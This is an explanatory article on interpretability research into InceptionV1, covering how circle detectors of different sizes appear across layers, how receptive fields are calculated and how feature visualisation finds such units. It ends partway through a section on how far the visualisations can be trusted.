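# The same shape detector at different sizes across the layers of an image classifier

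## What was found, and the terms needed to follow it

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A Google-led team built it in 2014, and it has become the most closely studied image classifier in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers have found circle detectors in it, which are units that respond strongly when a circle appears in one part of the picture. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that these detectors come in many sizes, with the small ones in early layers, close to the image, and the large ones in later layers.

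Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Chelsea Voss, Ludwig Schubert and Gabriel Goh reported the finding in two sentences and a figure, within a longer article about structures that repeat within networks. They first wrote that it is common to see the same feature at different sizes, "although usually the scaled features occur at different layers", and then gave circle detectors as the example. The word "usually" allows for two sizes of one feature in the same layer, but they did not say how often that happens.

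The figure shows example units, but the article gives no diameter in pixels for any of them and no graph of how a unit's response changes as a circle grows. For rotation, the authors cited experiments on curve detectors in which they turned an image and watched the response pass from one detector to the next, but they cited no matching experiment for size.

Olah and colleagues compared repeated features to a function that a programmer has pasted in many places in a program. Anyone who recognises the copies has to understand the function only once. Similarly, if the circle detectors really are copies and don't just look alike, explaining the small one explains most of the large one; otherwise, each needs its own explanation.

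### Layers, channels and receptive fields

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described the network, GoogLeNet, in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They built it for a yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose categories are fine enough to separate a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers with learned weights. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the one before, and the last produces a score for every category.

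Most of these layers are convolutions. A convolution lays a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3, over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the results. It then repeats this with the same grid across the rest of the image. The result is a map showing how well each spot matches the pattern in the weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains the idea with the children's game "Where's Waldo". One Waldo detector sweeps across the whole scene and scores every patch by the same rule.

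One set of weights produces one map, so a layer needs many sets to detect many patterns. Each learned filter, applied at every position, is a channel, and a neuron is that channel at a single position. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used the same distinction in *Feature Visualization* when they generated images to excite either one neuron or a whole channel. The layer mixed3b has 480 channels on a grid of 28 by 28 positions, which makes 376,320 neurons but only 480 patterns to understand. A "circle detector" is normally a channel, even when papers call it a neuron, and a label such as 3b:379 means channel 379 of mixed3b.

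Interpretability researchers name the layers, in order from the image, conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on. The "mixed" layers were new to this network. Each runs 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters side by side, along with a branch that keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, and then stacks the outputs. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process visual information at several scales at once before combining it. Channels in the same layer can therefore draw on areas of different widths, so the layout allows a smaller and a larger circle detector in the same layer. This is an inference from the design, but it is a reason to take "usually" seriously.

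The stride of a layer is the gap, in pixels of the original photograph, between neighbouring positions on its grid. For mixed3b it is 8 pixels, since 28 positions span 224 pixels. The receptive field of a neuron is the patch of the photograph that can affect it. Both grow with depth, and a larger stride makes the receptive field grow faster. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation*, the top neuron in a stack of three 3 by 3 convolutions has a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If the first two convolutions move two positions at a time instead of one, the receptive field is 15 pixels wide.

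This explains part of the finding. A neuron cannot respond to the whole of a circle wider than its receptive field, so the earliest layers cannot contain detectors for large circles. But a neuron with a wide receptive field could still respond best to a tiny circle in the middle of it, so the circles detected can be larger in later layers, but they don't have to be.

### Equivariance and invariance

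Equivariance, the term in the title of the 2020 article, means that a change in a network's input alters its internal response in a correspondingly predictable way. If the response stays the same, the network is invariant to that change. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, treat invariance as a special case of equivariance in which the change to the response is zero.

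Translation, meaning a sideways or vertical shift, is the standard example. When a photograph moves 8 pixels to the right, the pattern of activity in mixed3b moves one grid position to the right, except near the borders. Convolution has this property, called equivariance, because it uses the same weights at every position. A shift of 3 pixels has no exact counterpart on a grid with a stride of 8, so Olah and colleagues set stride aside when they used this example. A score for whether Waldo is anywhere in a picture should be invariant instead. A network can get close to that by taking the highest value on the whole Waldo map, which stays the same wherever the peak lies.

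Convolution offers no such guarantee for size. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (Altstidl, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) notes that convolutions are not equivariant to changes of scale and generalise poorly to objects of different sizes. Similarly, *Grids*, a chapter of the Geometric Deep Learning textbook, notes that the design of a convolutional network does not explicitly account for small rotations and enlargements. Weights shaped like a small ring match small rings anywhere in the image, but they do not line up with a ring twice as wide. A network that needs to detect both has to learn a separate detector for the larger ring during training.

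Olah and colleagues found many cases where training had done this. Their clearest example is a family of ten curve detectors, which respond to the same curve at different angles. When the image is rotated, activity moves from one detector to the next, so swapping the neurons has the same effect as rotating the image. If the same idea applies to circles of different sizes, enlarging the image should move activity from a detector of small circles to a detector of larger ones.

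The parallel with rotation is loose, though. The ten curve detectors are all in one layer, while the circle detectors are mostly in different layers, so enlarging the image would have to move activity from one layer to another. The authors conceded that some of their families do not fit the mathematical definition exactly. Some have "holes" where a member is missing, and in others the transformations have a weaker structure than the definition requires. They also warned that one unit in a family may be wired slightly differently from the rest. The circle detectors could therefore exist without being equivariant in the strict sense.

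### Why circles make the cleanest test

A circle looks the same at every rotation, so two circle detectors can differ in size but not in orientation. A curve matches itself only after a full turn, a straight line after a half turn, and the hatched textures that some units in InceptionV1 detect after a quarter turn. Two curve detectors may therefore differ in angle, size or both, and anyone comparing them has to separate the effects of angle and size.

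In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) examined a channel that seemed to detect concentric circles in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They probed it with quarter-circle arcs, choosing a radius and a direction for each arc to face. The channel's response rose and fell as either one changed. A complete circle looks the same in every direction, so only its radius has to be chosen. Its position doesn't have to be varied separately either, because the same filter applies everywhere in the image. Line thickness, colour and contrast can still affect the response, but an experimenter can hold them fixed.

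Circle detectors also arise naturally from the curve detectors in earlier layers. In the circuits that Olah and colleagues drew, a circle unit receives input from curve detectors at many angles, each positioned where its curve would fall on the circle's rim. Rotating the image changes which curve detectors are active but leaves the circle unit's total input roughly the same. The unit is therefore approximately invariant to rotation, which makes it useful for studying the effects of size alone.

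### Four claims that can fail separately

The finding combines four claims: the units detect the same shape, they prefer different sizes of it, the preferred size increases with depth, and the network builds the copies of the detector in similar ways. Olah and colleagues did not divide the finding this way, and they make the claim about construction later in their article. The division is useful because each claim needs different evidence and can be false while others are true.

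Sameness of shape is harder to establish than it looks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, a companion essay from March of that year, warned that many units resemble curve detectors on the surface and are really something else, such as detectors for spirals or sharp corners. To back up their reading of the curve detectors they assembled seven kinds of evidence:

- images that an optimisation procedure generates to excite the unit;
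- photographs from the dataset that excite it;
- drawn shapes;
- rotated examples, to see whether the next detector in the family takes over;
- the weights leading into the unit;
- the use that later layers make of it;
- a version of the detector with weights that the researchers set by hand.

None of these tests is specific to curves, so they can also be used to study circles. A test with drawn shapes should also include near misses. When Hamblin and colleagues showed their AlexNet channel right-angled corners instead of arcs, its response went negative at every size and angle they tried, which is decent evidence that the channel separates circles from squares. Some units respond to several unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A circle detector that also responded to unrelated things would be a poor copy of one that responded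 only to circles.

The same AlexNet channel calls for caution about the claim about size, because it responded to arcs over a broad range of radii. When Hamblin and colleagues cut the network down to the weights needed for one particular arc, the remaining network still responded to larger and smaller arcs facing the same way, but no longer to arcs facing elsewhere. They concluded that a single set of weights was handling many sizes. A detector of concentric rings may be unusual, since its pattern contains several radii, but it shows that a circle detector need not have one preferred size. A picture of what excites a unit most also cannot show how quickly the response falls at larger and smaller sizes. The essay gives a radius of around 60 pixels for the curve detectors of mixed3b, but the 2020 article gives no such figure for circles.

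Testing the claim about depth requires sizes measured in the same way across several layers. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, credits the 2020 finding and reports smaller and larger versions of the same feature in a different network, ResNet18, with the smaller version at the input of a block of layers and the larger one near its output. But Longon assumed that order from the start, which was reasonable because receptive fields grow with depth, and selected channels using a test that relied on the same assumption. The result is therefore consistent with the claim but doesn't test it independently.

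A detector is built by a circuit, which is a set of units and the weights that connect them. These weights can be read directly. Activity in an earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Olah and colleagues wrote that the general pattern that turns small curve detectors into a small circle detector also turns large curve detectors into a large one. They drew the weights for both but did not quantify the resemblance. Longon considers this kind of evidence more definitive than responses alone, arguing that scaled copies of a feature must have correspondingly scaled circuitry, but left that check in ResNet18 to later work. The 2020 article also includes an exception, a very early small circle unit that draws on line-like edge detectors instead of curve detectors. The claim that small and large detectors are built the same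 way may hold only from the layer where the network first has curve detectors.

The first step is to determine each layer's receptive field, which limits the size of the circles that layer could detect. The second is to find the units and measure their preferred sizes with drawn circles. Comparing their weights comes after that, because the comparison means little between units that may not detect the same shape. Whether the copies form an equivariant family, and what they contribute to recognising objects, depends on the results of these checks.

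## How large a shape each layer can see

*Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) describes a neuron's receptive field as the natural upper limit on the features the neuron can extract. The network's layout determines the receptive field, so anyone can calculate it without running the network or looking at its weights.

The calculation starts at the image, where a pixel sees only itself. The field is 1 pixel and the stride is 1 pixel. Each layer then updates both numbers from the width of its kernel, which is the grid of weights it lays over its input, and from its step, which is the number of positions the kernel moves at a time:

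new field = old field + (kernel width − 1) × current stride

new stride = current stride × step

The first rule holds because a kernel covers several neighbouring positions. The first position contributes its whole field, and each of the others adds only the pixels in its shift of one stride. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) gives the rule in this form and applies it to both convolutions and pooling layers, which keep the strongest response in each small window.

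In InceptionV1 the first convolution is 7 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time, so conv2d0 has a field of 7 and a stride of 2. The pooling layer after it covers three adjacent positions of conv2d0. The first position covers 7 pixels and the other two add 2 each, so the pooling layer has a field of 11. Szegedy and colleagues published the kernel widths and strides but not the fields, which the table calculates in the same way, always taking the widest branch.

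| Layer | Kernel width | Step | Receptive field (pixels) | Stride after the layer (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| pooling | 3 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| conv2d1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| conv2d2 | 3 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| pooling | 3 | 2 | 27 | 8 |
| mixed3a | 5 | 1 | 59 | 8 |
| mixed3b | 5 | 1 | 91 | 8 |
| pooling | 3 | 2 | 107 | 16 |
| mixed4a | 5 | 1 | 171 | 16 |

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solved the recursion to get a single sum, which is a convenient check. The sum starts at 1 and adds (kernel width − 1) × (stride of the layer's input) for every layer. For mixed3a, this gives 1 + 6 + 4 + 0 + 8 + 8 + 32 = 59.

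Most of the growth in receptive field size comes from pooling. Without the three pooling layers, the stride would stay at 2, and a neuron in mixed4a would have a receptive field 35 pixels wide instead of 171. In the next layer, mixed4b, the receptive field reaches 235 pixels, more than the width of the image, so from there on the image limits the size of a circle.

Araujo and colleagues point out that padding, the border of blank values a layer adds around its input, does not change these sizes. But a neuron near the edge of the grid has padding in part of its field. In mixed4a, only three or four of the 14 positions across have fields entirely inside the photograph, so an experimenter testing that layer with a large circle should put it near the middle.

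### Several sizes in one layer

The table is for the widest route through the network, but the narrower branches of each mixed layer cover less of the image. The pooling branch has a 3 by 3 window, so it covers as much as the 3 by 3 convolution.

| Layer | 1 by 1 branch | 3 by 3 and pooling branches | 5 by 5 branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 27 | 43 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 59 | 75 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 107 | 139 | 171 |

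These are maximum sizes, since they assume that a unit uses the widest units of the layer below. A unit in mixed3b that relied only on the 1 by 1 branch of mixed3a would see less. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) treats the receptive field of a branched layer as a set of sizes with a minimum and a maximum. By the same arithmetic, the set runs from 27 to 59 pixels in mixed3a, from 27 to 91 in mixed3b and from 43 to 171 in mixed4a. The ranges overlap a great deal, so the layout allows a circle detector in mixed3b to be smaller than one in mixed3a. The rising maximum may not be enough to explain the order that Olah and colleagues saw.

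The field size of a circle detector depends on which branch it is in. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that all 30 curve-related units in mixed3b, including the circles, spirals and S-shapes, are in the 5 by 5 branch. That branch has only 96 of the layer's 480 channels, and they put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10^20. The circle detectors in mixed3b therefore have a field of up to 91 pixels.

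In mixed3a, by contrast, the 5 by 5 branch holds all nine units that distinguish black-and-white from colour and no curve detectors, so that layer's curve detectors see at most 43 pixels across. If the circle detectors of mixed3a are in the same branches as its curve detectors, the limit for circles more than doubles in the next layer, although both layers have a stride of 8. This is an inference from the two counts, and checking which branch of the model each circle unit belongs to would settle it.

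The 91-pixel limit also means that circle detectors in mixed3b can't respond to whole circles with the same radius as the curves detected in that layer. *Zoom In* puts that radius at around 60 pixels, so a full circle would be about 120 pixels across. A 91-pixel window holds a little over a quarter of such a circle, which is enough for a curve detector. A unit in the same layer that detects a whole circle must respond to a smaller one, with a radius of 45 pixels at most.

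Voss and colleagues were cautious about using kernel size to explain where large shapes appear, because the 5 by 5 branches are also the smallest, and a small branch may specialise just because it has room for only a few kinds of feature. They also asked why, if kernel width were all that mattered, the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3a had no curves and the one in mixed3b had no colour. They guess that training creates a feedback loop in which the first half of a branch learns parts that the second half can use, and the second half increasingly learns features made of those parts.

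Those counts were of single channels, but some features are spread over many channels, which is called superposition. To find such features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, first trained one on only the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b, assuming that a feature would be concentrated in the branch with the smallest kernel able to capture it. In a later run on the whole layer, curve detectors were still among the features most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight there, and many others were spread across branches. A circle feature spread across branches would combine channels with fields of 59, 75 and 91 pixels.

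Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Bozoukov trained each autoencoder on about a billion samples of activity, using 32 active features to represent the whole layer at a given position, and then checked how much of each feature lay in each branch. The 5 by 5 branch of mixed4a contained features for complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suspected. In mixed4b, the same branch mainly contained features for animals in a particular pose or part of the picture, such as those facing left. In mixed4c, it contained both these and more general animal features. By mixed4d and mixed4e, the features were specific to species, many of them dogs. Colour features in mixed4d lay largely in the 1 by 1 branch.

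Bozoukov concluded that similar features stay at the same kernel width from layer to layer. The evidence is a set of examples rather than a full classification, and the change from geometric shapes in mixed4a to animals in mixed4b fits the conclusion poorly. The mixed4a result is the useful one for circles, because the complex-shape detectors in that layer's widest branch have receptive fields of up to 171 pixels. However, Bozoukov sorted the features by what they depict, so the study does not show whether larger versions of a shape tend to be detected by wider kernels.

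### Why the usable field is smaller

A pixel counts as part of the receptive field even if it barely affects the neuron, and pixels near the edge of the field usually have little effect. In the earlier example of three 3 by 3 convolutions with a 7-pixel field, the number of routes from each pixel in a row to the neuron is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. If all the weights are equal, the middle pixel has seven times the influence of a pixel at either end. In two dimensions, the middle pixel has 49 times the influence of a corner pixel.

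Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what happens as the stack grows. They measured a pixel's influence by how much the neuron's output changes when the pixel changes slightly, and called the region with a non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. In a deep stack the influence takes the shape of a bell curve. For *n* layers of equal weights with kernels *k* wide and a stride of 1, its standard deviation is

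√(*n*(*k*² − 1) / 12)

The effective field's width grows with the square root of the depth, while the full field's width grows in proportion to the depth, so the effective field covers a shrinking fraction of the full field. With five layers of 3-wide kernels, the full field is 11 pixels wide and the effective field, measured as two standard deviations either side of the centre, is about 7 pixels wide. With twenty layers, the full field is 41 pixels wide and the effective field is about 15.

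The derivation assumes much simpler networks than InceptionV1, but simulations with random weights came close to its predictions. Luo and colleagues also looked at trained networks, including one that labels street scenes. Its top layer had a full field 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after, which is still less than a third of the full width.

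A measurement that predates this theory is more useful for circle detectors because it covers several layers of one image classifier. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the images that excited a unit most, covered an 11 by 11 pixel patch at about 5,000 places and recorded how the response changed. In a network of the AlexNet design trained on ImageNet, the measured field at the first pooling layer was 18 pixels wide out of a possible 19. It was 37 out of 67 at the second pooling layer, 51 out of 99 and 60 out of 131 at the next two convolutional layers, and 70 out of 195 at the last pooling layer. The measured field grew at every step, but much less than the maximum possible field. Field size also varied between units in the same layer, with a spread of about 22 pixels around the average in the last pooling layer.

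Later studies also found that the effective field is smaller than the full field, but they differ on how it grows with depth. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) measured the last convolutional layer of nine trained networks from the ResNet family. ResNet-50 has a full field of 427 pixels and ResNet-152 one of 1,451, yet the bell curves fitted to their effective fields had nearly the same standard deviation, about 60 pixels. Kim and colleagues took this as evidence against growth with the square root of depth. But two standard deviations on either side of the centre span about 240 pixels, and the images were 224 pixels wide, so the effective field may have stopped growing because it already covered the width of the image.

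Effective receptive fields have more room to grow in the middle of a network. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) compared these fields at neighbouring levels of an object detector built on ResNet-50. The fields matched only when the lower level was sampled at twice its normal spacing, and the higher level's stride is also twice the lower level's. This is consistent with the effective field roughly doubling where the stride doubles.

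In *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023) used a method closer to the drawn circles that would test size in InceptionV1. They showed neurons in AlexNet and another classifier, VGG16, a striped disc and enlarged it until the response reached 95% of its peak. Beyond the early layers, about half the neurons both reached that point at between 30% and 70% of the full field and varied enough in their responses to study further. Enlarging the disc past the best size often made the response fall, more so in later layers. The outer part of a field can therefore inhibit the neuron, an effect that an average of positive influence would miss.

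None of these measurements was made on InceptionV1. If its layers lose the same share of their receptive fields as AlexNet layers with similar full fields did in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the fields of mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a would shrink from 59, 91 and 171 pixels to roughly 36, 48 and 68. These extrapolations give only a rough idea of the size of the correction.

Effective field sizes are not hard limits either, because they usually describe an average over many units or images, and a circle detector is not an average unit. Luo and colleagues showed that a kernel with its weight at the corners has the widest effective field. For a kernel 5 wide, putting all the weight at the two ends makes the standard deviation about 40% larger than spreading it equally. A circle detector that draws on curve detectors around its rim has a similar arrangement, so it may well use more of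 its outer field than neighbouring units do.

### Three rings

The first layer in which a single neuron can see a whole ring 12, 40 or 120 pixels across depends on the width of the neurons' receptive fields and on where the ring falls in the image. The fields of neighbouring neurons are centred one stride apart, so the centre of a ring can be up to half a stride from the centre of the nearest field, both horizontally and vertically. For some neuron to see the whole ring wherever it falls, the fields must be at least as wide as the ring plus one stride.

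The 12-pixel ring is one pixel too large for conv2d1's 11-pixel field. Conv2d2 has a 19-pixel field and a stride of 4, so the ring fits inside a field with room to spare wherever it appears in the image.

The 40-pixel ring first fits in mixed3a, but only in some branches. The 1 by 1 branch sees 27 pixels, which is too few. The 3 by 3 branch sees 43, which is enough only if the ring is almost exactly centred on a neuron. With a stride of 8, a branch needs to see 48 pixels to fit the ring wherever it appears. Only the 5 by 5 branch, which sees 59, is large enough, and Voss and colleagues found no curve detectors there. In practice, mixed3b may therefore be the first layer that could hold a dependable detector for this ring. The estimated effective field of mixed3a also supports this, because at 36 pixels it is smaller than the ring.

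The 120-pixel ring is too wide for mixed3b and first fits in mixed4a. The field of mixed4a's 1 by 1 branch is too small at 107 pixels, but that of its 3 by 3 branch is 139 pixels, slightly more than the 136 needed to cover the ring at any position. But if the usable field is nearer 68 pixels, the rim would have little effect on most neurons in mixed4a, and a good detector for this ring might appear only in mixed4b or later.

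In principle, a network could do without any such neuron if its last layers assembled the ring from fragments. Experiments on a related task suggest that this works badly when the fragments are small. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* describes networks trained to detect a contour made of separate short elements. Their convolutional filters covered only 11, 17, 31 or 33 pixels and were followed by layers that covered the whole image. Networks whose filters could fit only one element at a time did poorly, those with filters of 31 or 33 pixels did better, and an ordinary AlexNet, whose receptive fields widen gradually, did best.

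## Finding circle detectors with feature visualisation

A unit's receptive field limits the size of circle it can detect, but most units with a large enough field detect something else. To find the circle detectors, researchers usually start with feature visualisation, which changes an image in small steps until it strongly activates the chosen unit. If a ring appears in repeated runs that start from different noise, the unit is a candidate circle detector.

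### How the method works

The network's weights stay fixed while the image changes. The experimenter first picks an objective, which is the number to push up, such as the activation of one neuron. The image starts as random noise. The network processes it, and the calculus normally used in training gives the gradient, which is how much the objective would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The procedure then nudges every pixel in the direction that helps:

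new image = old image + step size × gradient

This is gradient ascent, and it takes thousands of repetitions.

*Feature Visualization* shows that optimising an image without constraints produces mostly noise and fine patterns that excite the network strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why, but they traced part of the problem to pooling layers and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. The remedy is to add constraints, called regularisers.

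Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They remove noise but also discourage sharp edges, which a circle detector may need. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that it has to excite the unit even when slightly altered. This removes patterns that depend on exact pixel alignment but preserves rings. The strongest regularisers use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. They give the most realistic pictures, but they make it hard to tell what came from the network and what came from the second model. If the second model was trained on many photographs of eyes and wheels, for example, it might pull every ring towards the size of those objects.

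The 2017 method also changes how the computer stores the image. It adjusts the strengths of waves of different lengths that add up to the image, rather than the pixels themselves, and scales the waves so that they all have equal energy. It also recodes the colours so that they vary independently. These changes leave the best possible images the same but alter the steepest route uphill, which in practice produces smoother pictures in less time.

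The published recipe runs for 2,560 steps. At each step it pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to 5 degrees either way, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding.

A single picture may still show only one of several things that excite a unit. To show more of them, the objective can include an extra term that rewards a batch of pictures for differing from one another. For channel 97 of mixed4a, this produced four different curvy patterns. The extra term can also add unrelated features. The article gives the example of eyes, which could mislead a search for circle detectors because eyes are round.

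### Settings that affect the size of the ring

The choice of objective matters most. Most images in the 2017 article were made by maximising a whole channel, and its appendix explains that in early layers this produces a tiling, because each neuron responds to only a small area of the image. Mixed3b has 784 positions, and the channel objective rewards a ring at every one. *DeepDream at the Neuron Level* argues that it is better to optimise a single position, because hardly any real image contains the same feature everywhere.

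Tiling can also change the size of the rings. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a channel's response to a ring of diameter *d* is a bell curve that peaks at 40 pixels with a standard deviation of 10. The number of rings that fit in the picture falls with the square of their diameter, so the channel's total activity is proportional to

exp(−(*d* − 40)² / 200) / *d*²

This is largest when *d*(40 − *d*) = 200, which gives a diameter of about 34 pixels, so the picture would show rings 15% smaller than the channel prefers. With a standard deviation of 5, they would be only about 3% smaller, so correcting for the bias requires already knowing how sharply the channel is tuned. Real pictures are more complicated because neighbouring rings can overlap and share arcs. Visualising a single neuron avoids the problem.

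The usual choice is the neuron in the middle of the grid. Lucent, a software library for making these pictures, selects it by default. A grid with an even number of rows and columns has no exact middle, so Lucent uses the lower-right neuron of the central four. In mixed3b, that neuron is 4 pixels right of the image's centre and 4 pixels below it, so the ring should be centred there too.

Random shifts do little harm with the channel objective, because the same filter applies everywhere. With a single-neuron objective, they move the ring relative to the neuron's receptive field. A conv2d2 neuron has a field 19 pixels wide, so a 16-pixel shift would move a centred 12-pixel ring completely outside it. A mixed4a neuron has a field 171 pixels wide, and a centred 120-pixel ring would still be entirely inside it after the same shift. The standard settings therefore blur small detectors much more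 than large ones, which makes them harder to compare. Shifts of a pixel or two would be safer in the early layers, though they would leave some extra noise.

Rescaling matters less at these settings. It makes a 40-pixel ring appear at between 38 and 42 pixels, so the optimised picture might have a thicker rim, and the ring's diameter would be uncertain by about 5%. That is tolerable if neighbouring members of the family differ in size by a factor of two, but a much wider range of rescaling would hide the difference. Rotation doesn't change a ring centred on the point of rotation.

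Not everything in the finished picture affects how strongly the neuron fires. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a study of a different family in InceptionV1, argues that any pixel that has changed from the starting noise must have changed because it made the neuron fire more. This is too strong if the procedure adjusts waves, because changing one wave changes pixels across the whole image. The study also attributes some of the patterns in its pictures to areas that are probably outside the neuron's effective receptive field. A faint outer ring is therefore poor evidence that a neuron responds most strongly to large circles.

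### The circle family, layer by layer

Earlier in 2020, before the circle finding appeared, the same group sorted all 1,056 channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. They used visualisations, dataset examples, the weights leading into each channel and how the next layer used it. The table combines their families with what Olah and colleagues later reported for mixed4a, and adds the widest receptive field in each layer.

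| Layer | Circle-like detectors | Widest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | One very tiny circle detector | 19 |
| mixed3a | A variety of small circle and eye detectors | 59 |
| mixed3b | Circles, loops and evolutes | 91 |
| mixed4a | Large circles and evolutes | 171 |

Conv2d2 has only one circle detector, while about a quarter of the layer's channels detect lines. The other shape detectors in the layer are for tiny curves, corners and diverging lines. They all respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape, so the circle detector probably responds to a short arc as well and is best thought of as a precursor.

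The circle detectors in mixed3a take input from the curve detectors and the tiny circle detector in the previous layer. The group listed them together with eye detectors. An eye is roughly a dark disc inside a lighter surround, and a channel that needs both parts is not a plain circle detector. The family has several small members or only one or two, depending on how strictly one separates the two types.

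Mixed3b has detectors for far more kinds of shape. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that covered the work, counted over a dozen complex categories in this layer, including one for circles and loops. Evolute detectors are a separate family that responds to curves facing away from a centre, the reverse of what circle detectors respond to. Like circle detectors, they have no preferred orientation and come in more than one size.

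Olah and colleagues' wiring diagrams show a progression in size, with a small circle in mixed3a, a medium evolute in mixed3b, and a large circle and a large evolute in mixed4a. Because the medium example is an evolute, the diagrams compare circles at only two sizes. Mixed3b has circle detectors that could fill the gap, but they would need to be examined in the same way.

The labels "tiny", "small", "medium" and "large" are visual estimates. They are almost certainly right for the extremes, since a whole circle more than 19 pixels across does not fit in the receptive field of a conv2d2 detector. The possible sizes overlap between mixed3a and mixed3b, so the estimates are less reliable there.

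The group sorted the channels into families entirely by human judgement, and called the families ad hoc. They suspected that some were real, but many others were "categories of convenience" or ones in which they had little confidence. They had studied a few channels in enough depth to fill whole articles, but had spent only a few minutes on many others. Automatic labelling would not necessarily have done better. One method that matched channels to a fixed list of concepts linked channel 372 of mixed3b most closely to cats, whereas the group thought the channel detected whiskers pointing left.

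The sorting went channel by channel, so it could also miss a circle feature spread over several channels. Feature visualisation can handle such a feature if the objective is a weighted sum of channels, such as a direction found by a sparse autoencoder. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

OpenAI built a website called Microscope that shows visualisations of every neuron in several widely studied vision models, so that other researchers can check claims of this kind. Someone who doubts that a channel detects circles can start by looking at its visualisations there.

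### Another family that comes in two sizes

High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or coarse texture on the other, as at the edge of an object in focus against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen of them in mixed3a, which together cover every direction. The evidence that they detect this contrast is good. Visualisations show it even when optimised for variety, and the photographs that activate channel 136 include a microphone's grille and the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. The researchers also tested artificial textures and found that each detector responded most strongly to a limited range of directions.

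The group that sorted the early layers noted larger versions of the high-low frequency detectors in mixed4a, as channels 245, 93, 392 and 301. Like the circle detectors, these recur at a larger size in a later layer, so the circles look less like a special case. But the group mentioned the four channels only in passing. The tests with drawn textures measured how the mixed3a detectors respond to direction and to the ratio between the two frequencies, so it is still unclear how the larger ones behave.

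The meaning of "larger" is also less clear for high-low frequency detectors. A circle has one diameter, but a larger high-low frequency detector could cover a wider area, prefer coarser textures, or both. Enlarging a photograph increases both the area and the coarseness of the texture, so a detector that covered twice the area but preferred the same fine texture would not be a scaled copy. Feature visualisations of the larger detectors may suggest which properties change, but settling the question would require drawn textures that vary area and coarseness separately.

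### A curve that turned out to be the rim of a cup

Sorting by appearance becomes harder in mixed4a. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines channel 406 of that layer, which seemed to respond to upward-facing curves but also to curves at two other angles. Photographs that excited it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the researchers concluded that it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

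The other two angles may come from the same shape. A tilted circle appears in a photograph as an ellipse, with two gentle curves along its length and two tight ones at its ends. A detector of the whole ellipse could respond weakly to each of these parts. Showing the detector drawn ellipses could test this guess.

Whether 4a:406 belongs in the circle family depends on what the family is for. Someone interested in the objects would include it, since the rim of a cup is a circle, but someone comparing sizes would probably leave it out, because a single diameter doesn't describe the shape the detector responds to most strongly. A circle 100 pixels across, seen from 30 degrees above its plane, appears 100 pixels wide and 50 pixels high.

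Cammarata and colleagues treated the case as a sign that interpretation can be subjective. In most of the network, detectors for abstract shapes and detectors for real objects are in different layers, and mixed4a is the transition between the two. The researchers thought several apparent curve detectors in this layer were better understood as detectors of particular objects. Many of these detectors are in the 5 by 5 branch, which seems to specialise in three-dimensional shape.

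The same doubt applies to the large circle detectors. They are in the layer where an apparent curve detector turned out to detect cups, so a channel that looks like a circle detector in a visualisation may really detect wheels or plates. It would then not be a larger version of the small circle detector in mixed3a, even though both respond to round shapes. The largest detectors in the family therefore most need checking against photographs.

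### How far the pictures can be trusted

The main argument for feature visualisation is that it distinguishes what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause. Photographs that excite a unit contain many things, while optimising an image for that unit adds only what raises its activation. Several groups have tested whether the optimised images help people predict what a unit will do.

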